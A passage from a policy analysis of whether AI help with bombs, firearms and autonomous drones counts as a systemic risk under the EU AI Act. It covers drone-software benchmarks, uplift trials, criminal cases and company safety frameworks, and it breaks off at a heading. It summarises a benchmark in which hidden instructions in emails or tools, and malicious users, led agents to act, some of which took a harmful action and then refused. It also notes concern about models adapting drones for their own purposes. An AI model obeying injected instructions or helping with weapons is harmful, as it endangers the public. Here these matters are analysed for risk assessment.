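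When Andon Labs ran each simulation ten times, Fable 5's average met the baseline on only three parts, and average performance lagged about six months behind the best single runs. For misuse, though, the best run may matter more. If a model's software works in one run out of five, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one working version (1 − 0.8^10), and with a simulator they can identify it before flying anything.

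The drones flew slowly, in one office with few people. Anthropic and Andon Labs accept that assessing operational capability would take more realistic experiments, but they think the benchmark provides information about autonomous targeting and tracking. That seems right, because finding and following a person is a large part of what the software in a small autonomous weapon has to do, whatever the drone carries. The benchmark leaves out wind, distance, interference and everything to do with the weapon itself.

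### What an aerospace engineer found

*DroneBench*, by the aerospace engineer Holder, is a separate benchmark with almost the same name. It goes deeper into the engineering and has four tasks: working out how an unfamiliar system responds to commands, estimating a drone's position from patchy sensor data, flying a simulated drone to a target position, and training a model to steer by arrows in pictures. Holder's own solutions mostly took an hour or two each.

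Claude's overall success rate rose from about 20% to 60% in three months, between the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. The older models usually got the concepts right, but made one or two serious coding mistakes and failed to find them. The newer ones searched for solutions much more systematically. This supports the earlier suggestion that frontier models help most with the long debugging that drone software needs. The evidence for the picture-based task is thin because Holder ran it only once per model, due to the cost. All the tests took place in simulation.

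Holder nevertheless doubts that uplift is the main danger. Holder considers the field "not that hard" because the knowledge fits into a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and thinks a sufficiently motivated attacker could have managed it in 2022. A single drone also can't do nearly unlimited harm, as a biological weapon might. Holder worries more about models that can adapt drones for their own purposes, and Andon Labs' *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* includes a similar comment about loss of control.

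The point about 2022 is a real objection to calling the risk specific to frontier models. If the only people who would attack with self-guided drones are people who would have learned to program them anyway, the newest models add little. But many people are not "sufficiently motivated". The same engineer thinks models can now "straightforwardly assist non-experts", and someone who would never have spent months learning control theory may well spend an evening with a chatbot. Programming tests cannot measure how many such people want to attack anyone. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact, a much lower standard than unlimited harm.

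### Models that steer directly

In both drone benchmarks, the models mostly write software and then let it run. Andon Labs considered having the models give movement commands one at a time, but found that this was too slow to follow anyone and that models were "really bad" at it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how well models can program a drone than of how well they can pilot one.

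Other researchers test direct control of robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated and real robots at different levels of abstraction, down to direct motor commands. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models practise ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, then face scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code they wrote. A similar test for drones would be useful, because an attacker's target will not look like the practice area.

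Even a model that steers well may be of little use on board a weapon. According to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, the most sophisticated models will probably need outside computing power, and an enemy can jam the link. Smaller models can run on the drone but do less. These are mainly military problems. An attacker at a football stadium may face no jamming, and can also avoid relying on a link by having a frontier model write small, specialised software in advance.

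### Refusal, knowledge and uplift

A refusal score is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and a knowledge or capability score is the share of questions or tasks it gets right. Neither measures uplift, which depends on what people do with the model. For example, a model might refuse 95 of 100 requests about explosives but still be able to give detailed information about them, all of which would be available to anyone who removed its safeguards. A weak model might refuse none of the requests and still be of no use to someone building a bomb.

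A refusal score can mislead even as a measure of safeguards. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each new wording is an independent attempt, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tests what AI agents do as well as what they write. The benchmark places agents in more than 50 environments that imitate services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks, in which either the user is malicious or an outsider hides instructions in an email or a tool. An automatic check then determines whether the harmful action took place.

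When the user was the attacker, the most vulnerable agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, complied in 59.6% of cases. Attackers succeeded more than 25% of the time even against Claude Code, the most robust agent. Most of the cases had nothing to do with arms, and the agents were relatively robust against "weaponization", which Chen and colleagues suspect results from the underlying models' training. Agents built on open-source models complied most often with malicious users. Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused. A test based only on the final text would count that as a refusal, which would be a serious mistake if the agent had launched a drone.

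High refusal rates for weapons are good news about mitigation, but they don't show that the risk is absent.

### Comparisons that bear on "specific to high-impact capabilities"

The legal test compares the most advanced models with older models and public sources, so a single model's score can't show whether the test is met. The table shows which of these comparisons each experiment makes.

| Work | What it measures | Older models | Public sources |
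|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Uplift, two teams | None | A team with the internet |
| Ilie and colleagues | Capability of a model alone | Opus 4.1, in a preliminary check | The 2025 team with the internet |
| Anthropic and Andon Labs | Capability of models alone | Yes, over several generations | None; the baseline team had AI help |
| Holder | Capability of models alone | The previous Claude generation | None; an engineer's own solutions |
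| Simonds | Capability of models alone | A small model with special training | None; one experienced person |
| Chen and colleagues | Success of attacks on agents | No comparison of weapons help | None |

Drone-Bench has the best comparison across generations, and it shows a large gap between the newest models and those of 2024. But none of the 15 models it tests is open-weight. A signatory most needs to include open-weight models in its comparison, because they remain available to attackers whatever the signatory does. If an open-weight model passed the benchmark a few months after GPT-6 Astra, the gap that made the risk specific to the most advanced models might already be closing.

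Together, these tests make it hard for a signatory to dismiss the risk from drone software without running its own test. They do not prove that the risk is systemic, because it still takes judgement to conclude from a model's ability to write such software that many more people could carry out an attack.

### What the Code-related benchmarks leave out

Two projects have organised public benchmarks around the Code, and neither provides a measure for conventional weapons. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each question tests. They first checked candidate models against 597 questions that human experts had classified. Agreement on capabilities was substantial, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 means no better than chance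 and 1 perfect agreement.

Only 17 questions tested CBRN capabilities, 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, and none tested whether a model can evade human oversight. Another 277 questions, or 0.14% of the total, were labeled as testing control of physical systems, but 245 of them come from BBQ, a benchmark on social bias. The classifier probably mislabeled these, since questions about stereotypes do not seem to test whether a model can operate a robot, and excluding them leaves 32 questions.

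Prandi and colleagues' list of categories drops the Code's phrase about "other such weapon" capabilities and keeps only CBRN. A question about bombs or rifles would have no obvious category, so their counts can't show how many such questions there were. They also left out coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, though general coding tests are at least indirect evidence of whether a model can help with drone software.

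In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues graded providers in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items selected from 19 public benchmarks. Each item appears in several rewordings and in a realistic work setting with invented documents. The dashboard can show a model's average score or its worst-case score, which counts only the worst response to each item. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 87.85 on average and 73.09 in the worst case, while the small Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.42 on average and 35.83 in the worst case.

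The dashboard also lets users adjust the safety score for capability. The adjusted score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a general capability score and w is the weight the user chooses. With w = 0, a strong model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 90, and a weak one with s = 60 and c = 20 scores 60. With w = 0.5, they score 60 and about 69, so the weak model looks safer. The adjustment is sensible because a model's good behaviour matters more when the model is capable. But c measures general ability, not help with any weapon, so no value of w makes the result a measure of uplift.

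The dashboard's grades cover only the four specified risks. In the overview, Anthropic and OpenAI both receive an A− for CBRN, which does not show how their models handle a request about a truck bomb. Emmerson and colleagues state that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance, and that some harms may be missing. Readers may not notice these limits. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

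### A trial that would measure conventional weapons uplift

None of these experiments had people work on a conventional weapon or a close substitute for one. A trial that did this safely would need four groups of people with similar backgrounds, all with a search engine and the usual public materials. The first group would have only these, the second would also have an older model that anyone can download, the third would have the new model as the provider intends to release it, and the fourth would have the new model without its refusals.

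Comparing the unrestricted new model with the older model would show whether the new capabilities matter, which is the comparison needed to establish that a risk is "specific". The group with only a search engine would show how much people can do with public sources alone. Comparing the two versions of the new model would show how much the safeguards reduce the help it gives.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the organisers want to detect. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly

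n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. To distinguish 10% from 25%, the organisers would need about 97 people in each group. To distinguish 22% with an older model from 25% with a new one, they would need about 3,100, which is hardly practical. But a three-point difference would probably not make a risk specific to frontier models anyway, unless the successful attacks were extremely destructive. About 140 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 22% to 37%. The organisers could also record how far people got and how long they took, as Anthropic did with the robot dogs, and learn more from each participant.

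Choosing a test task is easy for drones but difficult for explosives. Participants could program a simulated drone to follow a coloured ball around an unfamiliar course, with no human target and no payload. Nobody should make explosives for a study, so the organisers would have to use a harmless laboratory procedure that is about as easy to get wrong, or have vetted specialists grade written plans in confidence. Written plans are the weaker test, since a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. For printed firearms, a harmless mechanical device that demands similar precision might work. For guided munitions, recruiting small teams with engineering experience would make more sense than recruiting individual beginners, because few beginners could build one however much advice they received.

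A trial like this would take months, and a provider may release several models in that time. The provider could use quicker tests of the model alone to decide when a trial is worth running. If a new model does no better than a free older one on a benchmark like Drone-Bench, a large trial on drone software can probably wait. If the new model passes tasks that the older one fails, the provider has a specific reason to find out what a beginner could do with it.

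## Incidents and criminal cases involving AI and conventional weapons

People planning attacks have asked chatbots about bombs and guns since at least 2024. Police and prosecutors often publish some of the questions these people typed but rarely the answers, so it is usually hard to tell how much the chatbot helped.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without giving his name, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he also asked about the legal limit on buying exploding rifle targets in Colorado. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already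 available online and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

A search engine or a shop assistant could have answered most of these questions. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, still called the use of AI a "game-changer", and MPR News (2025) quotes him as saying he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. Fortune (2025) reported that the explosion slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. Livelsberger had shot himself just before the explosion. McMahill thought Livelsberger had intended more damage, so any information he got from the model did not make the attack work as planned.

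On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a far more powerful bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that it gutted the clinic and that officials said it was possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California. Bartkus died, and The Korea Daily's *Korean American Charged in Palm Springs Bombing, Supplied 270 Pounds of Explosives* reports that four others were injured. In January he had asked an AI chat application how to create a very powerful explosion, according to the criminal complaint, as reported by the Kyabram Free Press. The application's answers are not publicly known.

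Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, whom he had met in online forums opposed to human procreation, of supplying about 120 kilograms of a chemical used to make explosives. Park stayed with Bartkus for two weeks, and the authorities say the two men experimented in his garage. At Park's home, investigators found handwritten notes on explosives, including a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. This help could explain the bomb's power without any AI. But Bartkus consulted the chatbot three days before Park arrived (Los Angeles Times, 2025), so it may have influenced what they tried. Park died in custody in June 2025, before the allegations could be tested at trial.

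### The rifle that took spoken orders

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its voice model to a motorised rifle. In a viral video of the device, the developer says "we're under attack from the front left and front right" and tells ChatGPT to respond. The rifle then aims and fires at nearby walls. Nobody was hurt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the model was used to interpret the spoken commands.

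In this case the model was part of the weapon's controls, whereas the two bombers wanted information. The developer still told the device where to shoot, so it was hardly an autonomous weapon. Free software could already turn speech into simple commands, and the model probably added convenience and better handling of loosely worded instructions.

OpenAI's policy forbade using its service to develop or use weapons. The company told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had contacted the developer before the press asked about it. This is some evidence that a provider can detect this kind of use, although this developer had posted videos of the talking gun and so was easier to find than one who kept the project private.

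### Armed groups in India and Nigeria

A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed 11 people in November 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged ten people, including Jasir Bilal Wani, who allegedly asked ChatGPT about building rockets and mixing explosives. He also used YouTube, according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026), so at least some of the information he wanted was available without a chatbot.

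The agency connects ChatGPT most clearly with the rockets, which the group tested in a forest (Shrivastava (2026), in *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*). A car bomb caused the deaths. Advice on explosives could have helped with both the rockets and the bomb, but the published allegations, which are unproven, do not establish that it did.

The best evidence of sustained use comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, in a study for a Cambridge University programme on AI policy. Former commanders described AI teams of five to 20 people who worked on planning attacks and building bombs. Some interviewees said that AI helped them make better armed drones (ASIS International). The interviews show that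 an organised group found chatbots useful enough to train people to use them. They don't show how well the same group would have done with manuals and experienced bomb-makers alone, and former fighters may exaggerate or misremember.

The interviewees were last active in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. If the models available then did improve bombs and drones, the danger is more serious than a sceptic might think, but it is also harder to call specific to the most advanced models of 2026. A signatory would have to assess what its new model could add for a group that already had the older ones.

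### Plots in Europe

*Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

In September 2026 Hungarian police detained a 16-year-old boy in the city of Győr after an American AI company noticed threatening conversations and contacted the FBI, which passed the information to Hungary (Népszava, *Megbeszélte az AI-jal a 16 éves győri fiú, hogy tömeges atrocitásra készül*, 2026). The police say he discussed preparations for an attack, and weapons he could use, with a chatbot (PCWPlus, *Az FBI buktatott le egy magyar fiút, aki AI-chatbot segítségével tervezett terrortámadást*). No attack took place. The police account doesn't establish whether the chatbot gave him anything useful, or whether he could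 have carried out his threats.

The firearms cases in this record are mostly about choosing or using a firearm. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. No case here involves a 3D-printed gun, and no European case involves a model writing software for an armed drone.

### Drones over European airports

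Small drones have nevertheless disrupted air travel in Europe. Reported drone sightings closed Copenhagen Airport for nearly four hours on 22 September 2025. Munich Airport stopped flights on two successive evenings in early October. The first stoppage led to 17 cancelled departures and stranded almost 3,000 passengers. Brussels Airport closed twice on the evening of 4 November. Authorities did not confirm every sighting, but an airport may have to stop flights even for a false alarm.

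There is no public evidence that a general-purpose AI model had any part in these disruptions. They are evidence of how much economic damage small drones can do, which is relevant to the condition that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market.

The airport closures also count slightly against the importance of uplift. If someone can close an airport with a shop-bought drone, or perhaps only by making people think there is one, a model's help adds little to that attack. It would add more if it let one person fly many drones at once, or let drones keep flying without a radio link that the police can jam or trace. A signatory should therefore not treat the whole cost of the closures as harm that its model might cause.

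### What cases can and cannot show

These cases are good evidence that people try to use chatbots for violence, but weaker evidence about safeguards, because the chatbots' answers are mostly missing. Undercover tests provide some of the missing evidence. US federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid (Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*). According to ICCT, the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism found that a third of the 27 models it tested gave help useful to terrorists.

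We can't tell from a list of cases how often such help leads to an attack. If 60 of every 100 people who plan attacks already used a chatbot for everyday questions, about 60 of their plots might leave a chat history about weapons, even if the answers never made an attack more likely. The number of known cases will also rise as police get used to searching chat histories.

Recorded cases can also understate misuse, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider and will not come to the police's attention the way the boy in Győr did. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track open models that have been modified to remove refusals, and to treat their circulation as a major security concern.

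Overall terrorism figures show no sign so far of a large effect from AI. EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, and six people died (Cook (2026), *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). None was a mass-casualty attack. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 official reports from 23 member states and found that the threat persists but has not fundamentally changed. But with numbers this small, a few extra bombings could be chance or the start of a trend. Most of the 41 reports also date from 2025, so they cannot reflect models released since.

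A case also cannot show what would have happened without the model. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person "will eventually find most information". This seems right about Livelsberger, who had years of military training. It may be less true of a teenager who would have lost interest after an evening of searching. Determining whether the model made a difference would require at least the full conversation, what the person already knew, and the answers to the same questions available from older models and websites.

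### When a case is a "serious incident"

The Act's duty to report serious incidents could bring some of that information to the AI Office. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as serious if its direct or indirect result is death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

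A chatbot that answers a question about explosives has not obviously malfunctioned, so the duty to report depends largely on what counts as an "incident". The EU AI Act does not define the word, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 covers high-risk AI systems, not the duty of model providers. Recital 115 of the Act is more helpful because it requires a report when the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and misuse by a customer is a use of the model. Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm, so it cannot wait for proof.

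The table applies this test to the cases as if the duty had covered all of them.

| Case | Harm | Link to a model | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | A suicide, minor injuries and a wrecked vehicle | Mostly answers that were easy to find | Probably not |
| Palm Springs | A death and a gutted clinic | Questions about explosives, answers unknown | Probably, if the conversation gave real help |
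| Voice-controlled rifle | None | Clear | No, but arguably a near miss |
| Red Fort | 11 deaths | Clearer for the rockets than for the car bomb | Uncertain |
| Győr | None | Conversations about an attack | No, but possibly a near miss |
| Airport closures | Hours of disruption | None known | No |

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The rifle case meets this definition if the rifle could easily have hit someone, and the Győr case meets it only if the boy had some real prospect of carrying out an attack.

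The airport closures would probably fail the infrastructure test even if a model had flown the drones, because flights resumed within hours and the disruption was not irreversible. An attack that destroyed a control tower would be more likely to pass.

The duty did not yet apply to the Las Vegas, Palm Springs and rifle cases, which all came before August 2025. The definition has no express geographical limit, but the law is concerned with risks in the Union, so it is unclear whether a provider must report a bombing in Delhi. Reporting in doubtful cases should do a provider little harm, because the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

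### How a case gets back into the search for risks

A signatory considers serious incidents and near misses when it lists candidate risks, and it can also consider other cases as general information. The airport closures count as general information about drones, though no model was involved. After Palm Springs and the Red Fort charges, any signatory would find it hard to justify leaving homemade explosives off its list.

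A signatory may also have to reopen a finished assessment after an incident. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses among the grounds for updating a Model Report, even when they involve "a similar model", which can be a competitor's. If Mistral AI learned that a competitor's similar model had helped a bomber, it might have to reconsider its own conclusions about explosives.

Signatories should check the details in public incident databases before relying on them. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, treats the misuse of ChatGPT as a direct contributor to the car bombing, although the published allegations do not go that far.

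A provider's own records are better evidence than criminal cases. Measure 9.2 requires signatories to analyse the causes of a serious incident, covering the user's inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. A signatory can then put the same questions to an older model and a search engine to see whether its newest model made a difference. It must also report relevant patterns from its monitoring, which may include total numbers of near misses. A provider that knows how many of its users seek help with bombs, and how many get it, can estimate the frequency of misuse far better than anyone who has only the criminal cases.

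## What the Code's signatories assess and report

Providers keep their records of misuse private, so outsiders must judge a company's search for risks mainly from its published documents. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do not list help with explosives, firearms or armed drones as a separate risk. Anthropic comes closest because its policy mentions "weapons development", but its evaluations under that heading focus on AI research.

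### The published frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary policies on the risks each company considers most severe. Each company also wrote a document for regulators. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. For Google and xAI, the table relies on a comparison of company policies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

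| Document | Risks covered | Conventional weapons | Search for further risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Weapons development", as one field of automated research | Risk Reports must give the criteria for choosing risks |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
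| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; five more areas under research | None | A "holistic" assessment with outside advice, and periodic reviews |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | The Code's four named risks | None | Much the same, with the European Commission among the possible advisers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | None | A promise to keep assessing other areas |
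| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | None by name | No formal process |

The 2025 documents are weaker evidence of what companies do now. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI still used the framework to place Astra at that threshold. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy in 2026. The changes that Anthropic (2026) describes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 include outside review and the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but none adds another kind of weapon.

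*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Microsoft and Amazon. The first versions of both companies' frameworks, from February 2025, covered CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's also covered advanced autonomy, and Amazon's also covered automated AI research. Mistral AI is not on the list but may still have a framework. The Code requires signatories to give their Framework to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

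### Documents for the Code

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest example of a document written for the Code. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026, citing the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as the legal requirements behind it. For the purposes of the Code, the document is a public summary, so the AI Office presumably has a fuller version.

The summary covers only the four named risks, and it copies the Code's definitions of CBRN and cyber offence almost word for word. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A truck bomb can kill more than 50 people, so help with large bombs could meet the definition. OpenAI might reasonably think that its models contribute too little to such attacks,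 but it gives no reason for leaving them out.

OpenAI describes its search only briefly. It draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments, and "based on this analysis" it arrives at the four risks. The description doesn't mention the five broad types of risk from which the Code's search starts, or any candidate that OpenAI rejected, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI considered homemade explosives and dismissed them or never considered them.

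OpenAI's definition of loss of control goes slightly further than the Code's. It includes any autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder or assault if a human did it. This would cover a model that fired a weapon on its own initiative, even if its operators could still switch it off, but not a model that wrote targeting software at a user's request.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee a full assessment either. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but it is still developing a way to do this for harmful manipulation, and the summary defines no tiers for that risk. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. If it added drone software to the list, it might well start with monitoring and no tiers there too.

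Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law and with "other regulatory requirements", which it does not name. The announcement of the framework lists cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. It omits harmful manipulation, which Anthropic must also assess because it has signed the Code. The absence of bombs and drones from the list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic does not assess those risks.

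### "Weapons development" in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A model that could do the work of a missile manufacturer's research department would clearly meet this threshold.

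This danger differs from the one uplift studies examine. A model could help many beginners make better bombs while being far from able to replace a team of weapons scientists. The threshold is most relevant to guided munitions, but even there it is far higher than the Code's test of a significant impact on the Union market.

For now, Anthropic also measures the threshold only through AI research. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to roughly twice its earlier pace, probably because of automation. Neither test involves weapons engineering. Anthropic's reasons are that AI research probably suits current models best, is easier to assess than other fields, and could quickly bring about all the other threats.

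Those reasons are sound for automation on that scale, since a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers would probably also be very capable at weapons engineering. They are less convincing for narrower skills. A model may write good flight software long before it can run a research laboratory, and a company that waited until a model could run a laboratory would learn about its flight software skills too late.

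Anthropic has studied some of these skills. Its experiments with robot dogs and its work with Andon Labs on drones that follow a person are more relevant to conventional weapons than anything in its policy. When Anthropic compiles its list of candidate risks for the Code, it must consider such results as information about its models. It has not said publicly whether they led it to identify a new systemic risk. Its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, would be a natural place to say so, because in them the company must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

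### A rule, a filter and an assessment

Companies can address the misuse of their models for weapons in three ways that are easy to confuse. A usage rule prohibits certain uses. A refusal or filter stops some people who break the rule. An assessment estimates how much a model would help those people, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they could do. The Code's duty to identify systemic risks concerns the assessment.

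OpenAI bans weapons work and uses filters, but its public record contains no assessment of the risk from conventional weapons. It enforced the ban against the developer of the voice-controlled rifle. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes automated classifiers, human review and investigations after release. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its safety measures also address many risks whose harms are less severe than those the framework tracks. Neither document contains an evaluation, a threshold or an estimate of harm for conventional weapons.

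A high refusal rate doesn't measure how much the answers that get through would help a bomber, so a company that hasn't assessed that help can't know whether its filter is good enough or when a new model makes the same filter inadequate.

A usage rule can count against a company that never assessed the risk it covers. A company that forbids weapons work has obviously thought of the risk, so it would struggle to explain leaving it off a list of everything that "could" be a systemic risk. But the rule doesn't show that the risk is systemic, because companies also forbid many things that cause only minor harm.

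### How well the frameworks describe a search

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed scoring of these documents. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

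The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. To identify risks, a company should classify the known risks that apply to its models, look for unknown ones through open-ended red teaming, and model how each risk could lead to harm.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On identification, the median was 16%, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 47%. Microsoft received 13% for classifying known risks. Most companies scored close to zero on finding unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence and don't define a process for detecting new threats.

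These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also don't measure compliance with the Code. The Code has no separate duty to carry out open-ended red teaming for new risks, so a company could score near zero on that criterion and still follow Measure 2.1 by studying criminal cases and consulting explosives specialists. Stelling and colleagues published their results in December 2025, before OpenAI's summary for the Code and the third generation of Anthropic's policy. The low scores are still good evidence that most frameworks in 2025 did not explain how a company would notice a risk outside its usual categories.

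The Future of Life Institute's comparison partly shows what the companies had written instead. The Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with red teaming and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), which might reveal an unknown threat by accident. Google promised to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas. Meta had the most definite process. It holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new assessments if they find any. Meta was also the only company in the comparison that had publicly refused to sign the Code, so its example shows that such a process is feasible but not that signatories use one.

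Meta's method starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the ways a model could cause them. This should make it easier to notice conventional weapons, since people who start from an attack that kills hundreds at a stadium could soon think of bombs and drones. But the outcomes Meta considered most urgent were in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute also notes that xAI defines catastrophic malicious use by expected deaths and economic damage. A large conventional attack could exceed those figures, but xAI modelled threats in detail only for chemical and biological weapons.

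### METR's model framework

A company that wanted to describe a proper search for risks could copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code and written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. An earlier sample from METR identified only four categories of risk. In the August 2025 version, the developer first reviews the Code's five broad types of risk. It then always selects the four named risks, and adds others if they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact at scale. It also considers how quickly the harm would arrive and how hard it would be to repair. In the November 2025 version, METR added the condition that a risk could spread across the value chain, which brought the selection closer to the Code's three essential characteristics.

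In the August version, the developer promises that its model cards, which are public documents about each model, will describe the specific risks it considered and its reasons for including or excluding them. Keeping this promise would answer most of the questions in this section. For example, the developer might write that it considered 3D-printed firearms and excluded them because its model added nothing to existing guides, which would tell the public more than all the lists in the table.

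However, the template does little to prompt developers to consider weapons. Its examples of further risks include critical infrastructure, economic security and concentration of power. Its list of model capabilities mentions CBRN but omits the Code's phrase about "other such weapon" capabilities, as Prandi and colleagues also did when classifying benchmark questions. A company that relied on the template without checking the Code could easily miss the entry most relevant to conventional weapons.

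The template's suggested CBRN tier covers chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. If expected deaths decide which weapons need a tier, a large conventional bomb seems to need one more than a dirty bomb does. METR does not present the template as an ideal framework, so the omission of conventional bombs is hardly a considered judgement. But it shows how the CBRN label can focus attention on certain categories of weapon even when the stated concern is the number of victims.

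### Why the lists are short

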